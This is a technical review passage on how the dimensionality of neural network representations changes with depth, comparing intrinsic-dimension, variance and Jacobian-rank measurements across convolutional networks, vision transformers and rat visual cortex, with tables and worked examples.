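Huang and colleagues measured intrinsic dimension in AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 with TwoNN, a maximum-likelihood estimator and a new estimator of their own. All three showed it rising and then falling across the layers, so this shape is unlikely to be peculiar to TwoNN, though the height of the peak is much less certain.

Their new method uses the distances from each point to its neighbours and the angles between the directions to those neighbours. These angles become more alike as the dimension grows. The method compares the layer with simulated clouds of points of known dimension, up to 400, and picks the dimension whose distances and angles match best. One version matches both the average and the spread of the angles, and the other ignores the average. The table gives median estimates from both versions, at the layer where the second version's estimate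 peaks and at the output.

| Network | Relative depth of peak | Peak layer, average angle matched | Peak layer, average angle ignored | Output, average angle matched | Output, average angle ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 22% | 17 | 115 | 22 | 22 |
| VGG-16 | 24% | 18 | 197 | 18 | 20 |
| ResNet-18 | 47% | 37 | 248 | 29 | 33 |
| ResNet-34 | 43% | 37 | 245 | 24 | 31 |

In AlexNet and VGG-16, the dimension falls by a factor of five to ten from the supposed peak layer to the output if the average angle is ignored. If the average angle has to match, AlexNet has fewer dimensions at the supposed peak than at the output, and VGG-16 has the same number at both.

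The second version seems more reliable. The average angles in these networks fell below the range in the simulated clouds, and Huang and colleagues reproduced this problem in artificial data by making some points vary much more than others. When such data had 70 true dimensions, the first version estimated about 17 and the second about 61. This supports a high peak, but the correction is so large that a figure such as "100 to 120 dimensions" depends heavily on the estimator.

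### Natural and medical images

The position of the peak depends on the images. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *Pre-processing and Compression*, trained three VGGs and three ResNets on 11 datasets, four of natural images and seven of medical scans. Each network learned to separate two classes, such as scans with and without a tumour, from at most 1,750 images. They estimated the dimension in each layer from distances to 20 neighbours.

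On average the peak came at a relative depth of 0.57 for natural images and 0.35 for medical ones. Konz and Mazurowski suggest that medical tasks rely on less abstract features, so the network can finish its preparatory work earlier. The results for individual datasets make this less convincing:

| Dataset | Relative depth of peak | Dimension at peak |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.40 | 39 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.65 | 39 |
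| SVHN (photographed digits) | 0.77 | 26 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.47 | 14 |
| Brain MRI | 0.40 | 21 |
| Breast MRI | 0.23 | 23 |
| Knee X-ray | 0.65 | 26 |
| Chest X-ray | 0.40 | 34 |
| Bone and joint X-ray | 0.40 | 21 |
| Brain CT | 0.33 | 17 |
| Prostate MRI | 0.05 | 6 |

ImageNet peaks at the same depth as three of the medical datasets. The later average for natural images is due to CIFAR-10 and the two digit datasets, whose small images were enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, which may affect the early layers. Prostate MRI lowers the medical average, and without it the other six datasets average 0.40, the same as ImageNet. The depth of the peak varies considerably between datasets, but the comparison does not show that medical images as a group peak earlier.

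The height of the peak was more closely related to the images. Across the 11 datasets, it correlated at 0.89 with the estimated dimension of the raw images and was roughly twice that dimension. AlexNet shows a similar ratio in the measurements above, with 69.1 at its peak and 29.7 at the input. The ImageNet peak of 39 isn't comparable to the 2019 peaks of 100 to 120, because the two experiments used different estimators, different mixtures of classes and very different amounts of training data.

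### Rat visual cortex

Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022), in *Prune and distill*, looked for the same profile in the rat's visual cortex. They analysed existing recordings from 771 neurons in four areas, which process objects in the order V1, LM, LI, LL. The anaesthetised rats had been shown ten objects, each in 38 views that varied in size, position and rotation. The responses in each area therefore form a cloud of 380 points, and TwoNN can estimate its dimension as it does for a network layer.

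The estimate was lowest in V1 and highest in LI, with LM and LL in between. This order held however many neurons the analysis included. That matters because the recordings sampled only a small share of the neurons in each area, and the number recorded differed between areas.

Intrinsic dimension rises over three areas, but the only evidence for a fall is the single step from LI to LL, and that fall is much smaller than the one in convolutional networks. Muratore and colleagues note that the pathway continues past LL to at least one higher area that the recordings did not cover. They also suggest that the last layers of a classifier may correspond better to brain regions for memory and decisions than to visual areas. The recordings also miss the start of the pathway, since signals pass through the retina and thalamus before they reach V1. In addition, the rat point clouds mix ten objects,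 while the 2019 profiles were computed for one category at a time.

Muratore and colleagues also use the parallel to support Ansuini and colleagues' explanation for networks, that dimension could rise because processing removes information about brightness and contrast. In the rat recordings, single neurons carry less information about these properties in later areas.

Their own measurements in VGG-16 fit this explanation only in part. As the explanation predicts, training caused a large loss of brightness information in the first layer. But information about contrast increased up to the third convolutional layer, and information about the orientation of edges increased up to the fifth. In the table above, intrinsic dimension in VGG-16 peaks at the second pooling layer, which comes after the fourth convolutional layer, so single neurons were gaining information about contrast during most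 of the rise. The rat data show that a similar profile can occur in a very different visual system, but four areas are too few to establish what causes it.

### Transformers and models trained without labels

Evidence beyond supervised convolutional networks is recent and limited. According to *IdEst* (2026), research on intrinsic dimension in computer vision has largely been restricted to these networks, and the use of intrinsic dimension to evaluate self-supervised models is largely unexplored. Self-supervised models learn from tasks built from the images themselves, without class labels.

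Attention heads are the parallel parts of a transformer block that each move information between tokens. In the broadest of the newer measurements, *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) applies TwoNN to every head in several vision transformers, using 80,000 ImageNet images spread across the classes. Intrinsic dimension tended to increase over the first half of the model and decrease towards the last few layers, whether training was supervised, unsupervised or self-supervised.

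Intrinsic dimension also rises and then falls in transformers, though its peak seems to come later than the relative depth of 0.2 to 0.4 found in VGGs and ResNets. However, this result is for individual attention heads. A block adds the output of its heads to what the skip connection carries forward, and the intrinsic dimension of this sum could change differently across layers.

*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, Diego Doimo's doctoral thesis, examines iGPT, a transformer trained without class labels to generate images. Its intrinsic dimension clearly departed from the usual shape, reaching a minimum in the middle of the network. Around that minimum, an image's nearest neighbours mostly belonged to its own class.

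In classifiers, by contrast, categories usually emerge close to the output, where the dimension is also low. A low dimension may therefore indicate that a layer groups images by content, regardless of the layer's depth. In generative models, the dimension may rise again later because the model has to produce the details of an image at its output.

The evidence for the DINO family of self-supervised transformers is less direct so far. *Unlocking Pretrained Vision Transformers for Time Series Classification* (2025) tested DINOv2 on time series instead of photographs. The number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance was highest in the middle layers, which were also the best for classification. Because this count measures linear dimension and the inputs were not photographs, it is weak evidence about the intrinsic dimension of photograph representations.

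### What the estimates can measure

There is a mathematical objection to calling the early increase a rise in intrinsic dimension at all. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer prove that the true dimension cannot increase from one layer to the next in almost any standard network. They define the dimension at a point $x$ by how quickly the probability $\mu$ of finding data in a ball around $x$ shrinks with the ball's radius:

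$$d(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r}.$$

On a line this probability shrinks in proportion to $r$, and on a plane in proportion to $r^2$.

The proof relies on a typical layer stretching distances by at most a limited factor $L$. Weighted sums, ReLU, pooling and skip connections all have this property, and Schulte and Rügamer treat the attention step in transformers as a special case. The layer sends every data point within a distance $r$ of $x$ to within $Lr$ of its output for $x$. The ball of radius $Lr$ around that output therefore contains at least as much probability as the ball of radius $r$ around $x$, so the probability cannot shrink faster with the radius after the layer than before it. This means a layer can lower the intrinsic dimension, for example by flattening a plane into a line, but cannot raise it.

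Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the usual estimates don't indicate the true dimension, even for comparing layers with each other. The same increase appears when they estimate the dimension of each ImageNet category separately, so mixing categories doesn't explain it.

But the theorem concerns a limit that experiments with 500 images don't come close to. Suppose 500 points lie on a strip 1,000 units long and a tenth of a unit wide. Neighbours are typically a unit or so apart, so the width is negligible and TwoNN returns a value close to 1. If a layer stretches only the width until the strip becomes a square, the estimate rises to about 2. The true dimension is 2 both before and after the stretch, which only makes the second dimension large enough to detect.

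This is compatible with Ansuini and colleagues' explanation for the low dimension at the input. They argued that differences in brightness and contrast stretch a cloud of images along a few directions, and that early layers remove this stretching. Schulte and Rügamer similarly propose that the estimates mostly reflect how evenly the variance is spread over linear directions. In convolutional networks and vision transformers, including two DINOv3 models, they found that the estimates rise and fall with the entropy of the covariance spectrum.

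The objection therefore changes what the early rise means, but the rise is still relevant to someone who wants to edit activations. Edits have a finite size, so a direction in which activations barely vary matters little for them, even if it counts as a full dimension in the limit of small distances.

### From the profile to the claim about early layers

In VGGs and ResNets trained on ImageNet, intrinsic dimension starts low at the input and peaks between about a fifth and a half of the way through the network, depending on the estimator. It is already falling through much of the middle. On other images the peak can come much later. For photographed digits, the average peak lay in the last quarter of the network.

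A low intrinsic dimension in late layers also doesn't mean that the activations there use few linear directions. Suppose a layer of 200 neurons responds to a single property $t$ of the image, such as an object's angle of rotation, with the activations

$$a(t) = (\cos t,\ \sin t,\ \cos 2t,\ \sin 2t,\ \dots,\ \cos 100t,\ \sin 100t).$$

The intrinsic dimension is 1 because a single number, $t$, locates every point. But if $t$ varies evenly over the full circle, all 200 neurons have the same variance and are uncorrelated, so the participation ratio is 200 and each direction holds only 0.5% of the variance. The gap between the two counts in the last hidden layer of VGG-16 is a milder example of this effect.

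The intrinsic dimension is more informative for editing activations when you consider one image at a time. In the example, a small change in $t$ moves the activations along the tangent to the curve, and the direction of this tangent changes with $t$. If the activations in a late layer lie on a smooth surface of 12 to 25 dimensions, small, natural changes to an image can move them in at most 12 to 25 independent directions, and these directions differ between images. This bound applies only to changes that produce another image like those in the sample. Pasting a grey square over a dog's face could push the activations off the surface.

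## Measurements of variance across layers

Linear measures give much higher dimension counts in late layers than estimates of intrinsic dimension do. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, the linear count was about 200 and the intrinsic dimension was about 18. Across the networks that Ansuini and colleagues tested, the number of principal components (the directions with the most variance) needed to capture 90% of the variance was generally ten to a hundred times the intrinsic dimension.

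The linear count also depended much less on training. Ansuini and colleagues plotted it across the layers of a trained VGG-16 and one with random weights, using one ImageNet category at a time. The two curves had qualitatively the same shape, whereas the two curves for intrinsic dimension did not. This suggests that the shape of the linear-count curve mostly reflects the architecture and the photographs, which both networks share.

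The sample size limits the component counts in this curve. With 500 images, at most 450 components are needed to reach 90% of the variance, even in a layer of 800,000 units. The count of 200 is well below that limit, but two layers with thousands of dimensions each would both have counts just under 450 and would be hard to tell apart.

### Rising counts in convolutional networks

Majhi (2026), in *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations*, ran test images from CIFAR-10 through a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and computed the participation ratio at the end of each of the network's four stages. The last column below shows the ratio divided by the number of channels.

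| Stage | Channels | Participation ratio | Share of channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 6 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 512 | 13 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 1,024 | 33 | 3.2% |
| 4 | 2,048 | 43 | 2.1% |

The participation ratio, a measure of how many directions the network uses, grows about sevenfold and is highest in the last stage, while the number of channels grows eightfold. As a share of the channels, the ratio rises slightly over the first three stages and then drops to its lowest value in the last.

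Majhi does not state how the calculation of the ratios handled positions in the image or how many images it used. The listed widths are channel counts, so each position did not get its own column. The paper averages over positions at the last stage of its own smaller ResNets. Another measurement in the same appendix used 100 images from each of the ten classes. If the ratios came from those 1,000 images, Amin's small-sample formula would raise the estimate at the last stage from 43 to about 45, which is too small a change to affect the trend.

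A much larger set of networks shows the same tendency. Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, computed the participation ratio for 568 layers of 46 convolutional networks, mostly ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s. Some were trained with class labels, some were trained without them, and some had random weights. The study used 10,000 ImageNet photographs and averaged each channel over all positions to count kinds of image property rather than the places where they occur.

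The participation ratio tended to increase with depth. It was higher in trained networks than in untrained ones, and higher after training on varied photographs than after training on indoor scenes. This is compatible with the VGG-16 result, which concerns the shape of the curve, not its height. Elmoznino and Bonner left out fully connected layers, so their trend does not cover the last layers of AlexNet and VGG, where intrinsic dimension is lowest. A drop at the end can also occur in other designs, as in the 56-layer ResNet from *Neural Network Complexity of Chaos and Turbulence*.

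A high participation ratio seems to be useful for some purposes. Elmoznino and Bonner used each layer to predict recordings from 168 sites in a high-level visual area of two monkeys. Layers with higher participation ratios predicted the recordings better, even among layers at the same position in the network, which have the same width. They were also better at distinguishing 50 categories that the networks had not seen in training, given 50 example images of each.

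Ansuini and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with low intrinsic dimension linked to higher accuracy, but they used a different measure and a different task. Elmoznino and Bonner suggest that a network can do well on a fixed set of categories after discarding variation that it would need for new ones.

A single measure of dimensionality also leaves out much of the shape of their spectra. In many of the layers that best predicted the monkey recordings, the variance along the $i$-th component fell roughly in proportion to $1/i$. If a layer with 2,048 channels followed this rule exactly, its participation ratio would be about 41 and its effective rank about 280, and about 900 components would be needed to reach 90% of the variance. The last stage of ResNet-50, with a participation ratio of 43, could therefore have hundreds of further directions that each carry a little variance.

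Networks with identical architecture can differ in their linear dimension, because it depends on what a network learns as well as on its width. In *TopoNets*, Deb, Deb and Murty (2025) arranged the channels of ResNets on an imaginary two-dimensional sheet and added a training penalty that made neighbouring channels similar. They measured the participation ratio in all the convolutional layers with 20,000 ImageNet images. The ratio was lower when neighbouring channels were more similar, but it had no significant correlation with accuracy.

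### Cases of late narrowing

Some linear measurements fall in late layers. In *Using Effective Dimension to Analyze Feature Transformations in Deep Neural Networks*, Ravichandran, Jain and Rakhlin (2019) defined an effective dimension from the singular values of the activations for images of a single class. Across several datasets and architectures, it increased in the early layers and decreased further into the network. They suggest that the early layers perform a kind of whitening, which evens out the variance between directions. Ansuini and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the early rise in intrinsic dimension.

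So a late fall can appear even in a measure that cannot follow curved surfaces. It is harder to tell how much of this fall is due to training. Ravichandran and colleagues found that the rate of decrease corresponded with how well the model performed in training, which suggests that learning contributes. In VGG-16, however, the curve of linear dimensionality for single categories had the same shape before training, so part of such a fall could come from the architecture.

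The other case comes from *ToaSt* (Moon, Park and Waslander, 2026), a paper on making transformers more efficient. It measured activations in the feed-forward layers of Swin-Base, a vision transformer that works in stages, merging neighbouring patches in groups of four and doubling the width between stages. The feed-forward layers process each token separately, expanding its vector to four times the width and then shrinking it again. In the later stages, the share of components needed for 90% of the variance dropped sharply, and more of the activations were close to zero.

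Moon and colleagues took this as evidence of redundancy and removed up to 90% of the channels entering the second half of some deep feed-forward layers. They report that the pruning improved accuracy, which supports the idea that the network doesn't need many of these channels. But they measure components as a share of the width, which doubles between stages. If the number of components stayed constant, their share would halve at each transition and fall to an eighth over Swin's three transitions. The result therefore shows only that late layers use a smaller fraction of their channels. The last stage of ResNet-50 also used a smaller fraction, even though the number of directions rose.

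The number of tokens also affects the count. At the usual resolution of 224 by 224 pixels, the last stage of Swin-Base has only 49 tokens per image, while the expanded layer has 4,096 channels. At least 84 images are needed to supply as many tokens as channels, and with fewer images the sample limits the count. Sample size also affects their finding that a linear combination of the other channels could reconstruct a channel almost perfectly. When there are fewer tokens than channels, such a reconstruction is generally perfect whatever the network has learned.

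### Transformers with a constant width

Majhi also measured three vision transformers that have the same width in every block, again using CIFAR-10 images. CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions.

| Position in the network | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | CLIP ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way through | 9 | 15 | 7 |
| Halfway | 27 | 91 | 22 |
| Three quarters | 95 | 95 | 25 |
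| Last block | 46 | 26 | – |
| Final output | 56 | 81 | 40 |

The participation ratio rises over the first three quarters of every model's depth, increasing tenfold in ViT-B/16. It then falls considerably by the last block in ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16. The linear count for DINOv2 on time series also peaks in the middle layers.

In ViT-L/16, the ratio triples between the last block and the final output, from 26 to 81. The likely cause is normalization, which rescales the activations and is the only step between those two points in standard vision transformers. Elmoznino and Bonner warn that normalization can arbitrarily change the variance along a direction, which is one reason they advise against comparing dimensions across architectures.

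A single dominant direction can produce a jump of this size. Suppose a layer has 90 directions with a variance of 1 and one with a variance of 19. The participation ratio is $109^2/451$, or about 26. If normalization reduces the large variance to 1, the ratio rises to 91, although the other 90 directions have not changed. The effective rank would change much less, from about 65 to 91. The fall at the end of ViT-L/16 could therefore come from growth in one direction while the network still uses the others. In that case, an edit along any of the other directions would work as it did before.

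It is unclear whether these ratios describe the class token or the patches. Majhi measures a related quantity separately for each. For each layer, the paper takes the distances between images from different classes and computes the gap between the smallest distance and the 1st percentile, expressed as a fraction. With more dimensions, distances become more alike and the gap shrinks. Across 55 layers of vision models, the gap had a rank correlation of −0.71 with the participation ratio.

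In ViT-B/16, the gap for the class token shrank from 0.44 at block 3 to 0.15 at block 9 and stayed at 0.14 after that. For the average of the patch tokens, it shrank from 0.47 to 0.20 and then widened to 0.28. This would fit a late narrowing in the patch tokens but not in the class token. The pattern does not appear in ViT-L/16, where both gaps were smallest at the final output. The measure also depends on the single closest pair of images, so the evidence for a difference between the tokens is weak.

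In a small transformer trained on 100 ImageNet classes, Kapil and Upla found that the effective rank of the patches was low at the input, rose in deeper blocks, and stayed nearly level over the last few, with no late fall. The rank also increased over the 100 rounds of training in almost every layer. The direction of greatest variance accounted for a smaller share of the variance in deep blocks than in early ones, so the trend does not depend on the choice of effective rank as the measure.

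The class token at the output had the highest effective rank in that network, and its 384 units were largely uncorrelated. This value is not comparable with those for the blocks, because the block measurements mix the class token with 196 patch tokens from every image, while the output measurement uses the class token alone. The class token may already have had a high rank several blocks earlier without the block measurements showing it.

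### Where the disagreements come from

The studies vary in several respects at once, as the table shows.

| Network | Images | What was pooled | Measure | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (Ansuini and colleagues) | ImageNet, 500 per category | One category at a time; every unit kept | Components for 90% of variance | Same shape with random weights; about 200 at the last hidden layer |
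| ResNet-50 (Majhi) | CIFAR-10 | Ten classes; one value per channel | Participation ratio | Rises from 6 to 43 |
| 46 convolutional networks (Elmoznino and Bonner) | ImageNet, 10,000 | Many classes; channels averaged over positions | Participation ratio | Tends to rise |
| Several convolutional networks (Ravichandran and colleagues) | Several datasets | One class at a time | Effective dimension from singular values | Rises, then falls |
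| Swin-Base, feed-forward layers (Moon and colleagues) | Photographs | Tokens as separate rows | Share of width for 90% of variance | Falls in later stages |
| ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16 (Majhi) | CIFAR-10 | Ten classes | Participation ratio | Rises, falls by the last block, partly recovers |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (Majhi) | CIFAR-10 | Ten classes | Participation ratio | Rises |
| ViT-Small/16 (Kapil and Upla) | ImageNet, 1,000 from 100 classes | All tokens of all images | Effective rank | Rises, then levels off |

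Differences in width explain much of the apparent conflict between the results for ResNet-50 and Swin-Base. Both networks double their channels from stage to stage, but Majhi reports a number of directions, while Moon and colleagues report a fraction. Width cannot explain every rise in dimensionality, because the participation ratio also rises in transformers of constant width.

Averaging over positions probably makes dimensionality rise more steeply with depth in convolutional networks. Suppose a channel's activation at each of 100 positions is the sum of a part shared across the whole image, with a variance of 1, and an independent local part, with a variance of 9. The local part makes up 90% of the variance at each position. After averaging, its variance is 0.09, or about 8% of the total. An early layer that detects edges at particular places would lose most of its variation, while a late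 layer that responds to objects anywhere in the image would lose less. This may be why the first stage of ResNet-50 has a participation ratio of only 6.

When Elmoznino and Bonner kept all spatial positions, dimensionality still correlated with better predictions of brain activity, though less strongly. They saw no sign that including positions greatly changes the trends in convolutional networks. Their comparison mainly concerned performance, so it is only indirect evidence about how dimensionality changes with depth. Measuring dimensionality with and without averaging over positions, at every layer of one network, would show how much of the rise is due to averaging.

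Separating variation within classes from variation between classes largely resolves the conflict between the results of Ravichandran and colleagues and those of Elmoznino and Bonner. Suppose that in a middle layer the images of every class vary equally along the same 20 directions, and the class averages barely differ. The participation ratio is 20 both for a single class and for all the classes together. Now suppose that in a late layer the images of every class vary along only the same 5 directions, the averages of 100 classes differ along 50 others, and the variance is equal in all 55 directions. The ratio has fallen to 5 for a single class and risen to 55 for all the classes together.

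The growing dimension of class averages that Melander and colleagues found in ResNet-50 fits this account, as does a measurement by Majhi. Majhi reduced each layer's representation to five principal components, then divided the squared distance between two class averages by the variance within the classes. In a 56-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, this ratio rose from 0.5 near the input to 10 in the last stage, so differences between classes went from a minor part of the variation to the dominant part.

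The number of classes can reverse the trend. If the example above had only ten classes, their averages could differ along at most nine directions, so the ratio for the mixture would fall from 20 to 14. The ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 in *Representations Have Trajectories* finished with effective ranks between 11.6 and 14.5. These are much lower than the effective rank in the last stage of Majhi's ResNet-50, which must be at least as high as its participation ratio of 43. Both experiments used CIFAR-10 images, but Majhi's network had learned a thousand classes instead of ten.

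This comparison is loose because the networks and possibly the layers differ, but it suggests that the number of classes in training affects dimensionality more than the number in the test images. A network that has learned to tell many dog breeds apart will probably still separate them when all the pictures are labeled "dog". The late drop in dimensionality in networks trained on few classes also resembles the tunnel effect, a loss of rank in the later layers of networks that are large for their task.

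None of these factors clearly explains why dimensionality falls by the last block in the two larger transformers but not in the small one. The models differ in size and training data, and Kapil and Upla mixed all the tokens. If a single direction dominates the last block of the larger models, the participation ratio would exaggerate the drop in dimensionality. Majhi's ratios alone cannot confirm this, because many spectra can produce the same ratio.

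## How layers respond when one image is changed

The measurements so far compare the activations of different images. A layer's response to changes in a single image is easiest to analyse when the changes are very small, because the response is then almost linear and the Jacobian describes it. Each singular value of the Jacobian corresponds to a direction in pixel space and measures how far the activations move when the pixels move one unit in that direction. The rank is the number of non-zero singular values, so it is the number of independent directions in pixel space in which tiny changes to the image can move the activations.

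### The rank of the Jacobian in ImageNet networks

Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Rank Diminishing in Deep Neural Networks*, estimated this rank at 11 to 24 depths in each of six networks trained on ImageNet. Computing the full Jacobian for one image takes more than 150 gigabytes of GPU memory and several days for part of a ResNet-50, so they computed only 768 of its columns, one for each of the three colour values of every pixel in a central square of 16 by 16 pixels. The rank of this smaller matrix, the partial rank, can be at most 768. They prove that if the partial rank falls from one layer to the next, the full rank falls by at least as much.

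Feng and colleagues used the numerical rank to exclude rounding error. Its cut-off is a fraction of the largest singular value. They set this fraction to the precision of the stored numbers, $1.19\times10^{-7}$, times the number of singular values, which gives about 0.00009 for 768 singular values. Their pseudocode applies the cut-off to $J^\top J$, whose singular values are the squares of those of $J$, so in the pseudocode's version a direction counts if the layer's response to it is at least about 1% of the layer's strongest response.

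The partial rank fell from layer to layer in all six networks, along curves that resemble exponential decay. The networks were two ResNets, two transformers (ViT-T and Swin-T), and two that mix information between patches with plain layers instead of attention (GluMixer-24 and ResMLP-S24). The strongest part of this evidence is that the same pattern appears in such different designs.

The numerical rank can grow with depth, even though the exact rank cannot, if a layer amplifies weak directions more than strong ones and lifts them above the cut-off. The proof about partial ranks does not rule this out, because it also concerns exact ranks. The measured fall in numerical rank therefore shows that later layers make the response more uneven, which the mathematics alone does not prove.

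Jacobian rank can apparently fall with depth even without training. Feng and colleagues also computed the full Jacobian rank of a simple network with 50 layers of 1,000 units each and random weights. The rank fell exponentially with all three methods they tried for choosing the weights.

The partial rank may not describe the response to a whole photograph. The pseudocode sets everything outside the square to zero before running the network, and different neurons could be active if the surroundings were present. Squares elsewhere in the image gave similar curves in ResNet-50, but their surroundings were also blank.

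A second test in the same paper avoids this problem and measures activation changes more directly. Feng and colleagues added faint random noise to a whole photograph 50,000 times, recorded the activations at each layer, and counted the principal components whose variance was at least about 0.6% of the largest component's variance. The count, averaged over 100 photographs, decreased with depth in most of the networks.

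Each count describes how the representation of one photograph moves, so pooling different images cannot affect it. But random noise changes every pixel independently, while almost all natural changes, such as moving a lamp or recolouring a car, change many pixels together. The test shows that late layers respond to noise in fewer directions, but the dimension of the response to natural edits could change differently with depth.

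### Why the rank can fall while other counts rise

The Jacobian's numerical rank falls from the first layer, while intrinsic dimension rises through the early layers and the participation ratio often rises through most of the network. This may be partly because the Jacobian differs from image to image, so a few directions for each image can add up to many across all images.

The numerical rank also gives a weak direction the same weight as a strong one. Suppose an early layer stretches one pixel direction by a factor of 1 and 499 others by 0.05. With a cut-off of 1%, its numerical rank is 500. But if all pixel directions vary equally, almost half of the variance in the response lies along one direction, and the participation ratio is 5. If a later layer stretches 100 directions equally and removes the rest, both measures are 100. Between these two layers, the numerical rank falls to a fifth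 of its value while the participation ratio rises twentyfold.

A falling Jacobian rank does not mean that single-direction edits become more effective with depth. In this example, an edit along one direction would undo nearly half of the variance that noise produces in the early layer, but 1% in the later layer. To judge how effective such edits are, the full list of singular values at each layer would be more useful than the number that pass a cut-off.

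### Class scores that depend on one another

Feng and colleagues also examined how many directions of the last layer the classifier needs. They projected the activations onto the principal components with the most variance and looked for the smallest number of components that preserved 95% of the original accuracy.

| Network | Components needed | Width | Share of width |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 149 | 512 | 29% |
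| ResNet-50 | 131 | 2,048 | 6% |
| GluMixer-24 | 199 | 384 | 52% |
| ResMLP-S24 | 196 | 384 | 51% |
| ViT-T | 109 | 192 | 57% |
| Swin-T | 344 | 768 | 45% |

They describe all six results as low-dimensional. That description fits ResNet-50 well, but three of the networks need more than half of their dimensions. These counts also come from many different images, so they don't limit how many directions a layer's response can move in when one image is changed.

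ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and each class score is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations. If the activations mostly vary along a few hundred directions, 1,000 scores cannot all vary independently. Feng and colleagues looked for class scores that a few others could replace. For a class $i$, they solved

$$\min_{\lambda:\ \lambda_i=-1}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[(\lambda^\top W F(x))^2\big]+\eta\,\lVert\lambda\rVert_1,$$

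where $F(x)$ is the last layer's activation vector for image $x$ and $W$ turns it into class scores. The first term is small when a weighted sum of the other scores is close to the score of class $i$. The second term penalises large weights and pushes most of them to zero. The table gives some of the solutions, with the share of each class's images that the network recognised with the substitute score and with its own.

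| Network | Class | Substitute score | Recognised with substitute | Recognised originally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Hamster | 0.51 broccoli + 0.42 guinea pig + 0.26 mousetrap + smaller terms | 98% | 100% |
| Swin-T | Photocopier | 1.08 printer | 94% | 96% |
| GluMixer-24 | Cicada | −0.98 warthog | 84% | 92% |
| ResNet-18 | Violin | 0.77 cello + 0.23 acoustic guitar + smaller terms | 48% | 52% |
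| ResMLP-S24 | Velvet | All weights zero | 0% | 18% |

Some substitutes are plausible, such as a printer for a photocopier, but others, such as broccoli for a hamster, have no obvious connection to the class. Feng and colleagues think that classes compete for a limited number of dimensions. They also think this could make a network unreliable on unfamiliar kinds of images, but they did not test that.

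The paper gives ten examples per network and no count over all 1,000 classes, so it is hard to judge how common such substitutes are. It also reports accuracy over the whole validation set, which was the same with the substitute as with the original score in all five of these cases. Whole-set accuracy is not a sensitive test, because it was unchanged even for velvet, where the substitute failed completely.

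The relation between scores holds for activations that images produce, but not necessarily for edited ones. In the hamster example, some direction in the last layer still raises the hamster score and leaves the scores for broccoli, guinea pig and the others unchanged, unless the weights are exactly linearly dependent. Real images rarely move the activations in that direction, but an edit can, so it could separate two classes that always change together in photographs. The resulting activations would be unlike any the network normally has.

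### Whole-image edits

Edits that a person would notice are too large for the Jacobian to describe reliably. In *How Far Does a Shared Linear Map Go?*, Krey, Neukirch and Strodthoff (2026) studied such edits by comparing the activations for photographs of cars, birds and bedrooms with those for edited copies. Some edits were simple pixel operations: rotating or mirroring the image, making it grey, shifting its hue by 60 degrees, adding noise, or covering part of it with a coloured square. For others, an image-editing model followed written instructions, for example to paint a car blue, turn on its headlights, put a teddy bear on a bed or open a bird's beak.

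They recorded activations at three depths in ConvNeXt (a recent convolutional network), SwinV2 (a later version of Swin) and DINOv3. In the first two, the number of channels doubles from 256 to 512 to 1,024 over the three stages. At each position in the image, the channels form an activation vector $x$. For each edit, Krey and colleagues fitted a linear map that predicts the vector after the edit:

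$$\hat y = Wx+b.$$

The same $W$ and $b$ apply at every position and to every image. For rotations and mirroring, the researchers first moved the vectors to their new positions. They compared the linear map with more flexible models, including a small transformer that could use information from the whole image. They inspected the results with a separate generative model that turns activations back into pictures.

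In ConvNeXt and SwinV2, the linear map was often nearly as good as the flexible models, and the gap generally narrowed with depth. Colour changes worked at most depths. Turning on headlights was unreliable at the first stage, and adding an object worked reliably only at the deepest stage of these two networks. Results for DINOv3 were less consistent, and quality dropped markedly at the middle depth. Late layers therefore seem to represent edits to objects in a simpler form, at least in networks trained with class labels.

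A simple form in this sense can still involve many dimensions. For the last stage of ConvNeXt, the entropy of the singular values of $W$ ranged from 5.4 to 6.5, or effective ranks of about 220 to 665 out of a possible 1,024. Horizontal mirroring had the highest entropy, and the other geometric edits stayed below 5.8, or an effective rank of about 330. SwinV2 also had a few large singular values followed by a rapid decline.

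Krey and colleagues found that entropy varied more with the kind of edit at the two later stages than at the first. Differences between stages are hard to interpret because the maximum effective rank is 256 at the first stage and 1,024 at the last.

They then cut the maps down to the components with the largest singular values. At the last stage of ConvNeXt, the edit was often visible at the lowest rank they tried, but the background and the details of the car were poor. These improved as the rank increased, with little visible difference between 512 components and all 1,024. In some pictures, the edit was stronger at low rank and faded as components were added.

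Fewer edits survived at earlier stages when the map from old activations to new ones was limited to low rank. Turning the picture grey was visible at low rank even at the first stage. Turning on the headlights worked only at the last two stages, where the change was visible even at the lowest ranks. For the other edits in this comparison, only the last stage gave a recognisable result at low rank. These results concern the rank of the map, which can be very different from the rank of the activation changes, so they don't establish that the changes occupy fewer dimensions at later stages.

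### The rank of a map and the rank of the changes

The linear map has to reproduce the whole edited activation vector, including everything that the edit leaves alone. The predicted change is what remains after subtracting the original:

$$\hat y-x=(W-I)x+b,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. If an edit has no effect, $W=I$ and the map has full rank, but there is no change at all.

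Suppose an edit doubles the activation of neuron A in a three-neuron layer and leaves B and C unchanged. The singular values of $W$ are 2, 1 and 1, which gives a rank of 3 and an effective rank of 2.8. Those of $W-I$ are 1, 0 and 0, so every change lies along the axis of neuron A. Conversely, if an edit covers the whole image with one colour, the new activations are the same for every image, so $W$ can be zero while the changes have as many dimensions as the original activations.

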